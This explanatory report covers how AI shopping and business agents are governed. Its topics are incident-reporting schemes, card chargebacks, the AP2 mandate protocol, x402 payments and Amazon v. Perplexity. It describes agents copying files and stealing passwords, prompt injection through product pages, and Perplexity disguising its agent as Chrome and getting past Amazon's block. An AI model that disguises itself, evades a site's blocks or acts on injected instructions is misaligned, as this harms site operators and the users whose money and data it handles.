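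Immunity could be narrower than Flores feared. The aviation waiver protects pilots from the regulator's penalties but not from lawsuits by people they injure, and the FAA's rules exclude accidents and crimes from it. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a company that reported its agent's failed attempt to log in to a supplier's system, but not one whose agent got in and copied the files, and it would not stop the supplier from suing.

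The draft may also increase legal exposure less than TinyFish suggests. American courts already expect a company to keep relevant records once it can foresee a lawsuit, and they can penalise a company that destroys them. After a real break-in, the developer would therefore have to preserve most of this evidence anyway. A waiver would help most with reports of near misses, because nobody expects a lawsuit over them and the records might otherwise disappear.

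Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" against the proposal. That is weak evidence that companies will report, since the developers with the most serious known incidents were not members.

### Trade secrets in the evidence

An agent's prompts and traces can reveal how its developer built it, what its client wanted and what it copied from the victim, all of which would be useful to a rival. In the server example, the evidence contains the supplier's minimum prices, so a careless report would expose them again.

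The Frontier Model Forum addresses this by limiting how recipients may use what they learn. Its brief lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents, and all of them must serve safety or security. Compliance is hard to check, because a developer that reads how a competitor's agent got past a login page cannot forget it when designing its own agent.

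SAFE would send the details to a central body and publish only findings without names. That protects companies better when incidents are common. If only two developers have a model capable of a certain attack, removing the name does little to hide which one was involved. Accascina instead objects that companies could withhold merely embarrassing information by calling it dangerous to publish. He would keep reports confidential and lessons public, and would not let the company involved decide the exceptions alone.

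Companies could also preserve evidence without immediately handing it over. A developer could keep its complete log and, within the four business days, send SAFE a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone altered it. If a dispute arose later, an expert bound to secrecy could check the log against the fingerprint and extract only the relevant parts. This would not expose a log falsified before the developer took the fingerprint, but it would leave much less time to falsify one.

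### How far competitors may cooperate

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its information sharing to comply with that law. Cooperation on the pace of development is more sensitive. In September 2026 Amodei called for a temporary pause in developing the most advanced models. Wheatley reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed him and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind echoed the call. Other AI executives warned that a slowdown could help the leading developers establish their dominance.

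Incident reporting carries much less antitrust risk than a joint pause would. A pause would leave customers with fewer or later products, the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. A report that an agent stole a password doesn't limit what anybody sells. Reporting would become riskier if the reports disclosed launch dates or customers' terms. It would also become riskier if SAFE's members jointly refused to deal with a developer whose agents kept causing trouble, which the developer could call a group boycott. SAFE could reduce that risk by publishing its findings and letting each member decide independently whom to disconnect.

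Regulators could publish guidance to reassure companies about antitrust risk, as they have done for cybersecurity. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress passed a law the next year exempting such sharing from antitrust rules, but the law had an end date, and the exemption lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

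Guidance from antitrust regulators is probably enough for incident reports, which pose little threat to competition if they cover only what the agent did. But guidance only indicates how regulators will act, and it would not stop private parties from bringing antitrust suits. Developers that want to agree on a joint pause have a much stronger reason to seek an exemption first.

### Reports do not decide disputes

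Suppose the supplier receives its warning on 8 March and says it lost $400,000 because the buyer had seen its minimum prices. The developer replies that the agent copied the file but never opened it. Nobody at SAFE would rule on this dispute. The Linux Foundation describes the scheme as a way to learn from incidents, not to assign blame or enforce rules. The AI Office could penalise the developer for reporting late, but the penalty would not establish what the supplier lost.

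The supplier would also need the agent's traces to check the developer's account. Because the developer's report to SAFE is confidential, the supplier would have to persuade the developer to release the traces or ask a court to order their release. If the two companies could not agree on compensation for the damage, the supplier would have to sue, as it would without SAFE, but the records would be more likely to still exist.

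## Card chargebacks and disputes over what an agent bought

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can make a merchant return a customer's money without a court case. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the cardholder's bank takes the money back through the network, which is called a chargeback, and the merchant has to present evidence to recover it. Unlike the incident-reporting schemes, this process ends with a decision about who pays. But the networks designed it for purchases that people make themselves, and an AI agent can buy the wrong thing even when everyone involved has given permission.

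### Five parties and the contracts between them

Suppose a user (the cardholder) pays a hotel (the merchant) $180 with a Visa card. The bank that issued the card, called the issuer, pays for the room and collects the money from the user. The hotel's bank, called the acquirer, receives the payment on the hotel's behalf. Visa, the card network, carries messages between the two banks and settles what they owe each other.

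No single contract binds all five. The user has an agreement with the issuer, the hotel has one with the acquirer, and both banks have joined the network. Visa describes its rules as governing its "financial institution clients", which means the banks. The hotel must follow the rules because its contract with the acquirer requires it to. If Visa rules against the hotel, it debits the acquirer, which deducts the money from the hotel's next payout.

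This chain also protects the user if the hotel goes bankrupt, because the acquirer still owes the money, so acquirers have a reason to check merchants before taking them on. Two companies whose agents meet on the open internet have no such chain, and no solvent third party has promised to pay if either company disappears.

### From the claim to the final ruling

The user complains to the issuer, which chooses a reason code for the claim. According to the payment company Valitor, Visa divides disputes into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes. MidMetrics, which sells dispute services, lists codes that online merchants often face, including 10.4 for fraud where nobody presented the card in person, 13.1 for goods or services that never arrived, and 13.3 for goods that were defective or not as described. Code 13.7 covers cancelled services, such as a hotel booking,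 and in 2020 Visa added a certification to it for guaranteed reservations.

The chargeback's reason code determines what the merchant has to prove. If the cardholder claims fraud, the hotel must connect the booking to the cardholder. If the cardholder admits booking the room but wants a refund, the hotel must show that its cancellation terms allowed it to keep the money.

The issuer often gives the user a provisional credit during the dispute. According to the consumer guide ChargebackWin, the credit becomes permanent if the merchant's evidence fails, and the bank may reverse it if the evidence is convincing. For debit cards, US regulations generally require a provisional credit if the bank needs more than ten business days to investigate an alleged error.

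Visa handles fraud and authorisation claims through a procedure called allocation, in which its rules assign the loss automatically before anyone reviews the evidence. The acquirer can contest the result on limited grounds, such as that the merchant has already refunded the money, that the cardholder no longer wants to dispute the charge, or that there is compelling evidence against the claim (Visa, 2016). Consumer disputes and processing errors go through collaboration, in which the merchant sends its evidence first and the issuer decides whether to continue.

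If the two sides still disagree, they enter pre-arbitration, a last exchange in which either bank can accept the loss. If neither does, the network decides. The deadlines below come from the acquirer Elavon's *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes* and Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)*.

| Step | Fraud or authorisation claim | Consumer dispute or processing error |
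|---|---|---|
| Claim | Issuer opens it, usually within 120 days | Issuer opens it, usually within 120 days |
| Merchant's answer | Acquirer starts pre-arbitration within 30 days | Merchant sends evidence within 30 days |
| Pre-arbitration | Issuer responds within 30 days | Issuer starts it within 30 days, and acquirer responds within 30 |
| Arbitration | Acquirer files within 10 days | Issuer files within 10 days |
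| Longest total | 190 days | 220 days |

For fraud claims, Elavon counts the 120 days from the transaction, so a user who rarely checks what an agent has bought could miss the deadline. For some claims about late delivery, the count can start later, up to a limit of 540 days. Merchants usually have less time than the table shows, because their payment processor sets an earlier deadline to leave itself time to file.

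In arbitration, Visa reads the case and issues a ruling. ServiceNow's *Allocation workflow overview* notes that either bank can appeal if the case meets Visa's guidelines. Mastercard has an equivalent procedure. The loser pays the fees, which can reach $500 to $1,000 per case, according to Tagada's *What Is Arbitration* (2026).

Those fees make small disputes rarely worth arbitrating. If the hotel gives up at pre-arbitration, it loses $180. If it goes to arbitration, loses and pays a $500 fee, it loses $680. Arbitration is worth the risk only if the hotel's chance of winning exceeds 500/680, or about 74%. With a $1,000 fee, the threshold is about 85%. Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* reports that many businesses accept the loss before this stage, and that some payment providers won't take cases to arbitration at all. A final ruling therefore matters mostly as a threat, which isn't very credible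 in a $180 dispute.

### Why the losing side pays

In a chargeback, the card issuer recovers the money through the card network without the hotel's agreement, before anyone has settled who was at fault. The hotel then has to argue to get it back. Hugging Face had no such mechanism when it asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources, so it could only ask in public or go to court.

The rules also assign a loss when nobody can establish exactly what happened. If a thief uses a stolen card number online, the merchant bears the loss by default, even if both the merchant and the issuer acted honestly. The merchant can usually shift the loss to the issuer by using 3-D Secure, an extra check in which the issuer confirms the cardholder's identity, for example with a code or a fingerprint. For purchases in shops, according to ChargebackStop, another seller of dispute services, a merchant that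 ignores a card's chip bears the loss.

This liability shift rewards the merchant for requesting the check and gives the issuer a reason to perform it properly, since the issuer pays if a thief gets through. Agents could use a similar rule. A supplier that accepted an order without checking the agent's authority would bear the loss by default, and a buyer whose system had confirmed that authority could not later deny it.

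Visa also penalises acquirers whose merchants attract too many disputes. Its monitoring ratio combines fraud and dispute rates (PayPal, *Card Network Updates*, 2026). According to the payment company SeamlessChex, an acquirer pays $4 per transaction when its ratio reaches 0.5% and $8 at 0.7%. To stay below those limits, most processors cap each merchant's ratio at between 1% and 1.5%. A merchant that keeps exceeding the cap can lose its ability to take cards, which few hotels could survive.

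### False claims by cardholders

The same rules also help cardholders who lie. A guest can stay at a hotel and then tell the bank that somebody stole the card. The industry calls this first-party misuse, or friendly fraud. The merchant has to disprove the claim with its own records, and may not bother if the sum is small.

Visa (2026) counted 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. In another announcement, Visa (2026) said that fraudulent disputes and administrative inefficiency cause billions of dollars in avoidable costs each year. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses* (2025, updated June 2026) forecasts 359 million chargebacks a year worldwide by 2029, 37% more than in 2025. That implies about 262 million in 2025.

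Mastercard expects the 2029 chargebacks to be worth $46.1 billion, or about $128 each. It also estimates that merchants spend an average of $128 on fees and internal costs for each chargeback. If both averages hold, a merchant that wins a typical dispute only breaks even. An American bank spends about $9 to $10 handling a dispute.

Both networks sell services for preventing or fighting disputes, so they have an interest in making the problem look large. Their totals also mix false claims with honest ones. A cardholder who is lying, one who has forgotten the purchase and one whose child made it can all tell the bank the same thing, so the rate of false claims is hard to measure.

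Since 2023, Visa has let merchants defeat a fraud claim by showing two earlier, undisputed purchases on the same card whose details, such as the internet address or the device, match those of the disputed purchase. Shopping agents could weaken that defence. If an agent runs in its operator's data centre, its purchases may come from the same internet addresses as those of thousands of other users, so a matching address would be little evidence of which user was behind the order.

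### A purchase can be authorised and still be wrong

A user who connects a card to a shopping agent has authorised it to pay. The agent may still book a different hotel room from the one the user wanted, even if the bank's checks all succeed and the hotel delivers exactly what it advertised. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* attributes this problem to payment systems that assume a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. A person who clicks "buy" chooses the item and pays for it in one act, but when an agent buys, the user's choice and the payment are separate.

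The usual claims don't fit this mistake well. American law treats the use of a credit card as unauthorised only if the person using it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. Congress wrote the law with people in mind, but a bank could reasonably argue that the user gave the agent authority by connecting the card. A claim that the room was not as described also fails if the hotel described it correctly. The error occurred between the user and the agent, and the agent's operator is not one of the five parties to the payment.

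Stronger authentication doesn't settle disputes over what an agent bought. The 3-D Secure liability shift covers fraud claims, so a hotel that runs the check can still face a consumer dispute. A fingerprint shows that the user approved something, but not that the agent understood the request.

The monitoring penalties could also fall on the wrong company. Suppose a hotel takes 10,000 online card payments a month, and 60 of them lead to fraud reports or disputes, a ratio of 0.6%. A popular shopping agent then makes 1,000 of the monthly bookings and gets one in 20 wrong. If all of the affected users dispute the charge, the hotel has 50 more disputes and its ratio rises to 1.1%, above the stricter processors' cap. The hotel would have a good reason to refuse bookings from that agent, though whether the law allows it to is a separate question.

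The networks could count disputes by agent operator as well as by merchant. An operator whose agents kept misreading requests would then stand out, and a network could charge it as Visa now charges acquirers. The operator would first have to agree to the network's rules, as merchants do through their acquirers.

### What AP2's mandates record

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to preserve evidence of what the user wanted. It stores the user's instructions in mandates, which are signed digital records of what an agent may buy or do. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land. Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, so that no single company would control it.

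AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and the agent shows it to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers how the agent pays, and it goes to the user's digital wallet (or other holder of payment details), the merchant's payment processor and, where necessary, the card network. Each mandate can be either closed, approving one particular purchase, or open, setting limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find.

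If the user is present, the merchant first signs an offer. The user sees it on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that ordinary software controls. No language model may control this screen, because a faulty or manipulated agent could show the user one offer and get a signature for another. The user approves with a fingerprint or similar check, which produces the two closed mandates.

A user who will be away approves open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the closed mandates itself and presents them with the user's open ones. The open mandates in AP2's published examples expire after an hour.

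| Record | Who signs it | What it can prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The items, price and any other terms the merchant put in its offer |
| Open Checkout Mandate | User, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Which merchants and items the agent could choose |
| Open Payment Mandate | User, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | Limits such as the highest price and the permitted payees |
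| Closed Checkout Mandate | User or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Acceptance of this particular offer |
| Closed Payment Mandate | User or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Approval of this payment for this offer |
| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | Whether the merchant accepted the order |
| Payment Receipt | Merchant's payment processor | Whether the payment succeeded |

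Both closed mandates contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's offer. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the fingerprint from the offer and checks that it matches the one in each mandate, then checks that the receipts belong to those mandates. If the hotel had changed its copy of the offer to say "non-refundable" after the booking, the fingerprints would no longer match.

The mandates can also prevent some disputes. The merchant must refuse an order that breaks the limits in the open Checkout Mandate, and the wallet must refuse a payment that breaks those in the open Payment Mandate. Ordinary software does this checking, so a malicious web page that takes control of the agent can't make it exceed a $200 limit, though it could still make the agent waste $200.

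The limits work only if everyone reads them the same way. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the highest price as a whole number of cents, and its sample mandate expresses $200 as 20000. But another example on the same page gives a limit of 100.50, apparently in dollars. A wallet that read 20000 as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the user allowed.

### What the mandates leave out

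A user can't easily require a refundable room in version 0.2 of AP2. Its *Checkout Mandate* defines only two kinds of limit on what an agent buys: a list of merchants and a list of acceptable items, each with a product code. If every hotel gave its refundable and non-refundable rates different codes, the agent could list the refundable ones. But it would have to collect the codes before the user signed the mandate, and could not book any suitable room that appeared later.

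The first version of AP2 was more flexible. A user who would not be present for the purchase signed an Intent Mandate, which could include conditions such as refundability and the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. A user who was present signed a Cart Mandate for the finished basket. A separate Payment Mandate indicated to the network that an agent was involved. Code for the Intent Mandate on the software site Docs.rs has a yes-or-no field for whether the purchase must be refundable.

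A computer can check version 0.2's limits more easily than a sentence in English, but the limits capture less of what people care about. Developers can define a new limit for refundability, with exact rules for checking it, but it will help only at hotels whose software can apply those rules.

Who signs for the user also matters. In one arrangement, the user holds a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. In the other, the merchant trusts the agent's provider to show the user the mandate, obtain consent and sign with its own key. The second arrangement is simpler, but if the user later denies approving the purchase, the evidence comes from a company that may have caused the mistake.

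AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but leaves the decision to others. Its current specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep the records or how a bank obtains them. The card issuer may have the Payment Mandate but not the Checkout Mandate. It would then know that the agent was allowed to spend $200 at this hotel, but would have to find out from the hotel or the shopping agent what kind of room the agent accepted.

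The first version included a guide to common disputes, with a warning that each network would set its own liability rules. The guide's principle is that losses should nearly always be borne by "a real-world entity (user, merchant or issuer)". That list omits the company behind the agent, which is usually the only one able to fix an agent that misreads requests. Under the guide, an agent would be responsible only if it made a decisive choice that was wrong, and in practice its operator would have to pay.

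### What Visa and Mastercard have added

Visa released its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025 after a 4,700% rise in AI-driven traffic to American retail sites. The protocol helps merchants distinguish legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots. It is more useful to a hotel for checking whose agent is making a booking than for checking whether the agent is booking the right room.

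On 9 April 2026, Visa introduced Intelligent Commerce Connect, a pilot service that lets merchants accept purchases from agents that use different protocols (Visa, 2026). On 29 April, it extended Agentic Ready, a programme that began with European banks, to Asia Pacific and Latin America (Visa, 2026). Banks in the programme test agent payments with live cards and real merchants, and Visa (2026) reported that dozens of card issuers in Latin America and the Caribbean were already doing so.

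Between those two launches, on 18 April, Visa released a framework for agentic payments. It clarifies how merchants and consumers intend to automate purchases using criteria they set in advance, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). These criteria are the right place to start, because the outcome of a later dispute will usually depend on them.

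Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, gives an agent a token in place of the card number, so the bank can recognise and limit the agent's payments. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google and gave it to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how a user delegates authority, while Verifiable Intent provides proof of what the user approved. It links the user to a cryptographic key and lets each company see only the details it needs. A bank could then check the user's approval without relying on the agent operator's private logs.

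Such proof should make false claims harder. A guest who signed for a room can't plausibly blame a thief unless the thief also had the guest's phone. But merchants can use the signature just as effectively against an honest user whose agent wrote the wrong mandate.

### A refundable room under $200

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a refundable hotel room under $200, and the agent books a non-refundable one at $180. A month later the user cancels the trip, the hotel keeps the money, and the user asks the card issuer to dispute the payment as a cancelled service. Under Visa's ordinary dispute categories, who loses the $180 depends on where the mistake arose and what the signed records contain.

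The agent may have misread the request. If the user was present at checkout and the offer said "non-refundable", then the user approved that term, and the hotel can produce the signed mandate. The user will probably lose the dispute, and the issuer can reverse any provisional credit. This is harsh, because people use shopping agents partly to avoid reading the terms themselves. But the hotel sold the room honestly and had no way of knowing what the user had asked for.

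If the user was away, the result depends on the open mandate. The agent writes the mandate before the user approves it, so an agent that missed the word "refundable" may also have left that condition out. In that case, the user loses for the same reason as before. If the mandate did require a refundable room and the hotel's software could check that condition, the hotel should have rejected the order. It should bear the loss because it ignored a limit it had agreed to check.

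A user who loses the dispute with the hotel may still have a claim against the agent's operator. The best evidence would be the original conversation, which the operator holds and the mandates don't include. The operator might refund $180 to keep a customer, but its terms of service may disclaim responsibility for the agent's mistakes. The issuer can't take the money from the operator by chargeback, because the operator is neither the merchant nor the merchant's bank. If the operator had charged the card itself and then paid the hotel, as some travel agencies do, it would be the merchant and the user could dispute the payment against it.

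The hotel's agent may instead be at fault. Suppose it told the shopping agent that the user could cancel for free until the day before arrival. If the signed offer repeats this promise, the user has a very strong case. UCP (2026), a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the merchant to sign the checkout terms, so the hotel could not avoid responsibility for a false statement in those terms by blaming its agent.

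The user's position is much weaker if the promise appeared only in the agents' messages and the signed offer said "non-refundable". The shopping agent's operator may have a log of the messages, but the hotel could dispute the log's accuracy unless the hotel's agent had signed the messages. The shopping agent also made a mistake by not comparing the promise with the offer before accepting. A bank that follows the signed records would probably side with the hotel, even though the hotel's agent caused the problem. If the offer only linked to a web page of cancellation terms, the two sides would have to establish what the page said on the day of the booking.

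In the third case, the mandate is vague. Suppose the agent used a format like AP2's first version and recorded the request as "a flexible room under $200". The hotel let guests change their dates but did not give refunds. The user will probably lose here too, because the room fits one sensible reading of "flexible".

The hotel could have avoided the dispute by asking the user first. AP2 lets a merchant reject an unclear order and bring the user back to clarify it. Its documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. If three groups of seats fit, the seller can show all three to the user or sell the cheapest without asking. A hotel has little reason to ask, since each question may lose it a booking and the mandate will protect it if the user complains.

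Courts sometimes resolve an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. Here the agent wrote the mandate, not the user or the hotel, and the agent's operator could have programmed it to ask what "flexible" meant. A fair rule would make the operator pay for careless wording, but the chargeback process can move the $180 only between the user's side and the hotel's side. The networks could fix this by requiring operators to guarantee their agents' purchases, as acquirers guarantee their merchants' refunds.

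In practice the user might recover the money even with a weak case, because the hotel would spend $128, by Mastercard's average, to defend $180, and would risk an arbitration fee if the issuer persisted. The records could make defending a claim much cheaper if the hotel's software retrieved them automatically. That would help hotels against dishonest guests, but it would also remove the main reason they now give in to guests whose agents made a mistake.

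### Stablecoin payments have no chargeback

Some agents pay without cards or banks. x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets one piece of software charge another for each request. It uses status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that never came into use.

An agent asks a server for something, such as a page of data. The server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer of stablecoins, digital tokens usually worth a dollar each, and sends its request again with the signed transfer attached. The server or a payment service checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no bank controls. The agent then receives the data.

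Once the ledger has confirmed a transfer, x402 has no built-in way to reverse it. The seller can send the money back voluntarily, but there is no card issuer to take it back and no card network to rule on a complaint. Some stablecoin companies can freeze tokens, for example when a court orders it, but they don't settle disputes over purchases, such as whether a hotel misdescribed a room.

This makes sense for very small payments, because nobody would spend $128 on a dispute over a page that cost one cent. But small payments can add up when agents repeat them quickly. At the peak rate in Anthropic's capacity test, 30 requests a second, agents paying one cent per request would spend $1,080 in an hour, and their owner would have to recover the money from whoever received it.

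A spending limit therefore matters more with x402 than with a card. AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 while the user is away, so the two protocols can work together. If the software that signs the payments enforces the mandate's limit, it can block a payment that exceeds it before the money leaves.

Mandates help the user less once the seller has been paid. Suppose the user's agent had bought the $180 room with stablecoins, after the hotel signed an offer promising free cancellation. The user could prove that the hotel broke its promise, using the same records as in a card dispute, but would have to go to court to get the money back. Ordinary bank transfers made directly to the seller create a similar problem. To protect buyers in these cases, some developers want mandates to include clauses that send disputes to an arbitrator or have a third party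 hold the money until the seller delivers.

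## Amazon v. Perplexity: a court decides whether an agent may enter

A shopping agent can buy what its user asked for and still cause a dispute, because the shop may not want agents at all. Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that customers use to shop on Amazon through their own accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out. An appeals court cancelled the order in August because it thought the customers, rather than Perplexity, were entering Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool.

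### How the agent shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, contains an agent called the Assistant. A user who is logged in to Amazon might ask it to order printer paper. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the user's computer carries out. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's, according to the appeals court's account as summarised by the law firm Cooley in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

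SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using its shopping agents in about late 2024, and that Perplexity agreed but later started again with Comet. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon says Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser instead. Amazon also says that it added a technical barrier in August 2025, and that Perplexity bypassed it with a software update within a day.

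| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Amazon demands in writing that Perplexity stop |
| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sues in a federal court in California and asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues |
| 9 March 2026 | Judge Maxine Chesney grants the injunction but suspends it for seven days |
| By 17 March | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspends it until the appeal ends |
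| 11 June | Three judges hear the appeal |
| 4 August | They cancel the injunction and return the case to the lower court |
| August | Amazon asks the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider |
| 10 September | The Ninth Circuit leaves the August ruling in place |
| 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint |

The two suspensions prevented the injunction from taking effect, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes, so no court order ever kept the Assistant off Amazon.

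### Whose permission counts

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Cooley lists what a company must prove under the federal law:

- the defendant intentionally accessed a computer
- it had no authorisation to do so, or exceeded the authorisation it had
- it obtained information that way
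- the computer was a protected one, which covers almost any computer connected to the internet
- the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year

Judge Chesney's ruling focused on authorisation. She found that Perplexity had the customers' permission to enter their password-protected accounts but not Amazon's, and that it probably needed Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision.

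Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social-media accounts in one place. Users gave it their Facebook logins, and it used their accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power Ventures in writing to stop and blocked its internet address, so the company switched to others. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' permission had been enough at first, but not after Facebook told the company to stop. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend gave permission.

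*hiQ v. LinkedIn* could help Perplexity more. hiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can see without a password, and it upheld an order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. Under that reasoning, an agent could probably compare prices on Amazon's public pages without violating the CFAA. The reasoning helps Perplexity much less once the agent enters an account to place an order.

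On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided Amazon's case on access and did not rule on authorisation. It read "access" as entering a computer system, and held that only a person or company can do that under the CFAA. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one who entered. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had sent messages directly through Facebook. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but it too concerns whoever enters the system or causes the entry, so Amazon was likely to lose on that claim as well.

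The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use an agent to shop into criminals.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung had suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report reposted on Stockopedia. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity preferred to compare Comet with Safari, since nobody thinks Apple enters Amazon whenever someone shops there with Safari. But Safari doesn't choose what to click. The Assistant is more like a friend on a video call who sees the shelves through the customer's phone and says what to pick up, though a customer using the Assistant may not be paying attention.

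The ruling leaves open whether Amazon's customers have the right to bring an agent. Amazon can still argue that they don't, even if the customer is the one entering. The court says in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case in the same post as McCarthy, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Suing customers would be bad for business, but Amazon could easily suspend their accounts instead.

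Much now depends on the route the data takes. Many agents run in their operator's data centre and contact websites from there, which is closer to what Power Ventures did, and Cooley warns that these agents carry a greater legal risk. Yet wherever the agent runs, the customer could give the same instruction and receive the same printer paper, and the operator would see the same private account pages. The distinction follows the wording of the CFAA but has little to do with Amazon's stated concerns.

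### Amazon's reasons and Perplexity's

Amazon argues that Comet creates a security risk by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. A screenshot of an account page can show a home address or past orders. An agent that reads product pages written by outside sellers is also exposed to prompt injection, and Comet can spend the customer's money. The appeals judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing, but they were judging the evidence Amazon supplied, so their finding doesn't show that shopping agents are safe.

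Amazon also wants agents to identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. It compares agents to food-delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity answers that an agent inherits its user's permissions and so needs no separate approval. The delivery comparison is imperfect because a Comet user already has an Amazon account and buys in their own name.

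Websites have good reasons to want agents to identify themselves. A hotel that receives many disputed bookings, for example, can't otherwise tell which shopping agent keeps misreading requests. But Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome, so identifying the Assistant would have meant losing access. Developers will disguise their agents if websites block those that identify themselves and fail to detect those that don't. More developers might identify their agents if websites promised to refuse them only for published reasons, such as a security failure, but the CFAA does not require Amazon to make such a promise.

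Perplexity says Amazon is protecting its own business. Amazon earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising, which is worth less if software browses the site instead of people. It also has a competing assistant, Alexa for Shopping, which replaced its Rufus shopping bot in May 2026 and was added to the site's search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon could easily have both commercial and security motives. The commercial motive doesn't make its security worries false, but it is a reason to be wary of letting Amazon alone decide which agents are safe.

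Several outside groups supported Perplexity because they feared the effect on other software. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, noted that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that also work through volunteers' accounts. Under Amazon's reading of the law, a platform could have refused them access in writing and then threatened to sue them under an anti-hacking law.

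### What the court could do

Judge Chesney's order came 125 days after Amazon sued and about 16 months after Amazon first asked Perplexity to stop. The appeal decision came 273 days after Amazon sued. Visa's slowest disputes end in a final ruling after about 220 days, whereas Amazon still had only a prediction that it would probably lose on these claims. The case was still much faster than *Power Ventures*, which took more than seven years to reach its appeal ruling.

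The evidence was thin for a decision with such wide effects. Judges usually rule on a preliminary injunction before both sides have exchanged all their records. To get one, Amazon had to show that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Perplexity pointed out that the Assistant had been running for eight months before the order and that Amazon had submitted no evidence of damage to its reputation. Amazon argued in part that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the appeals judges considered this argument weak and abstract.

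Amazon now disputes the facts behind the August ruling. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that server evidence contradicted. The ruling was based on the assumption that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so proof that they do would undermine the ruling. A court is well suited to settling that question because it can order both companies to produce their logs and punish witnesses who lie.

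Judge Chesney's injunction would have barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems. It would also have required the company to destroy the data it had obtained that way and certify that it had complied, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports. Perplexity could have obeyed the ban fairly easily. The Assistant can't navigate without instructions from Perplexity's servers, so a few lines of ordinary code could have withheld them whenever the user was on Amazon. That would have been more reliable than telling the language model to stay away. The order to destroy data is harder to check, since Amazon can't see what Perplexity has kept and would have had to rely on Perplexity's certification.

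An injunction would accomplish much less against an agent that runs entirely on its user's computer. A court can order the developer to stop distributing the software, but the developer may be unable to recall copies that people already have. Comet was unusually easy to target because Perplexity stayed involved in every purchase. The Ninth Circuit nonetheless held that this involvement did not mean Perplexity had accessed the website, so a company can have enough control to stop an agent without legally being the one that gained access.

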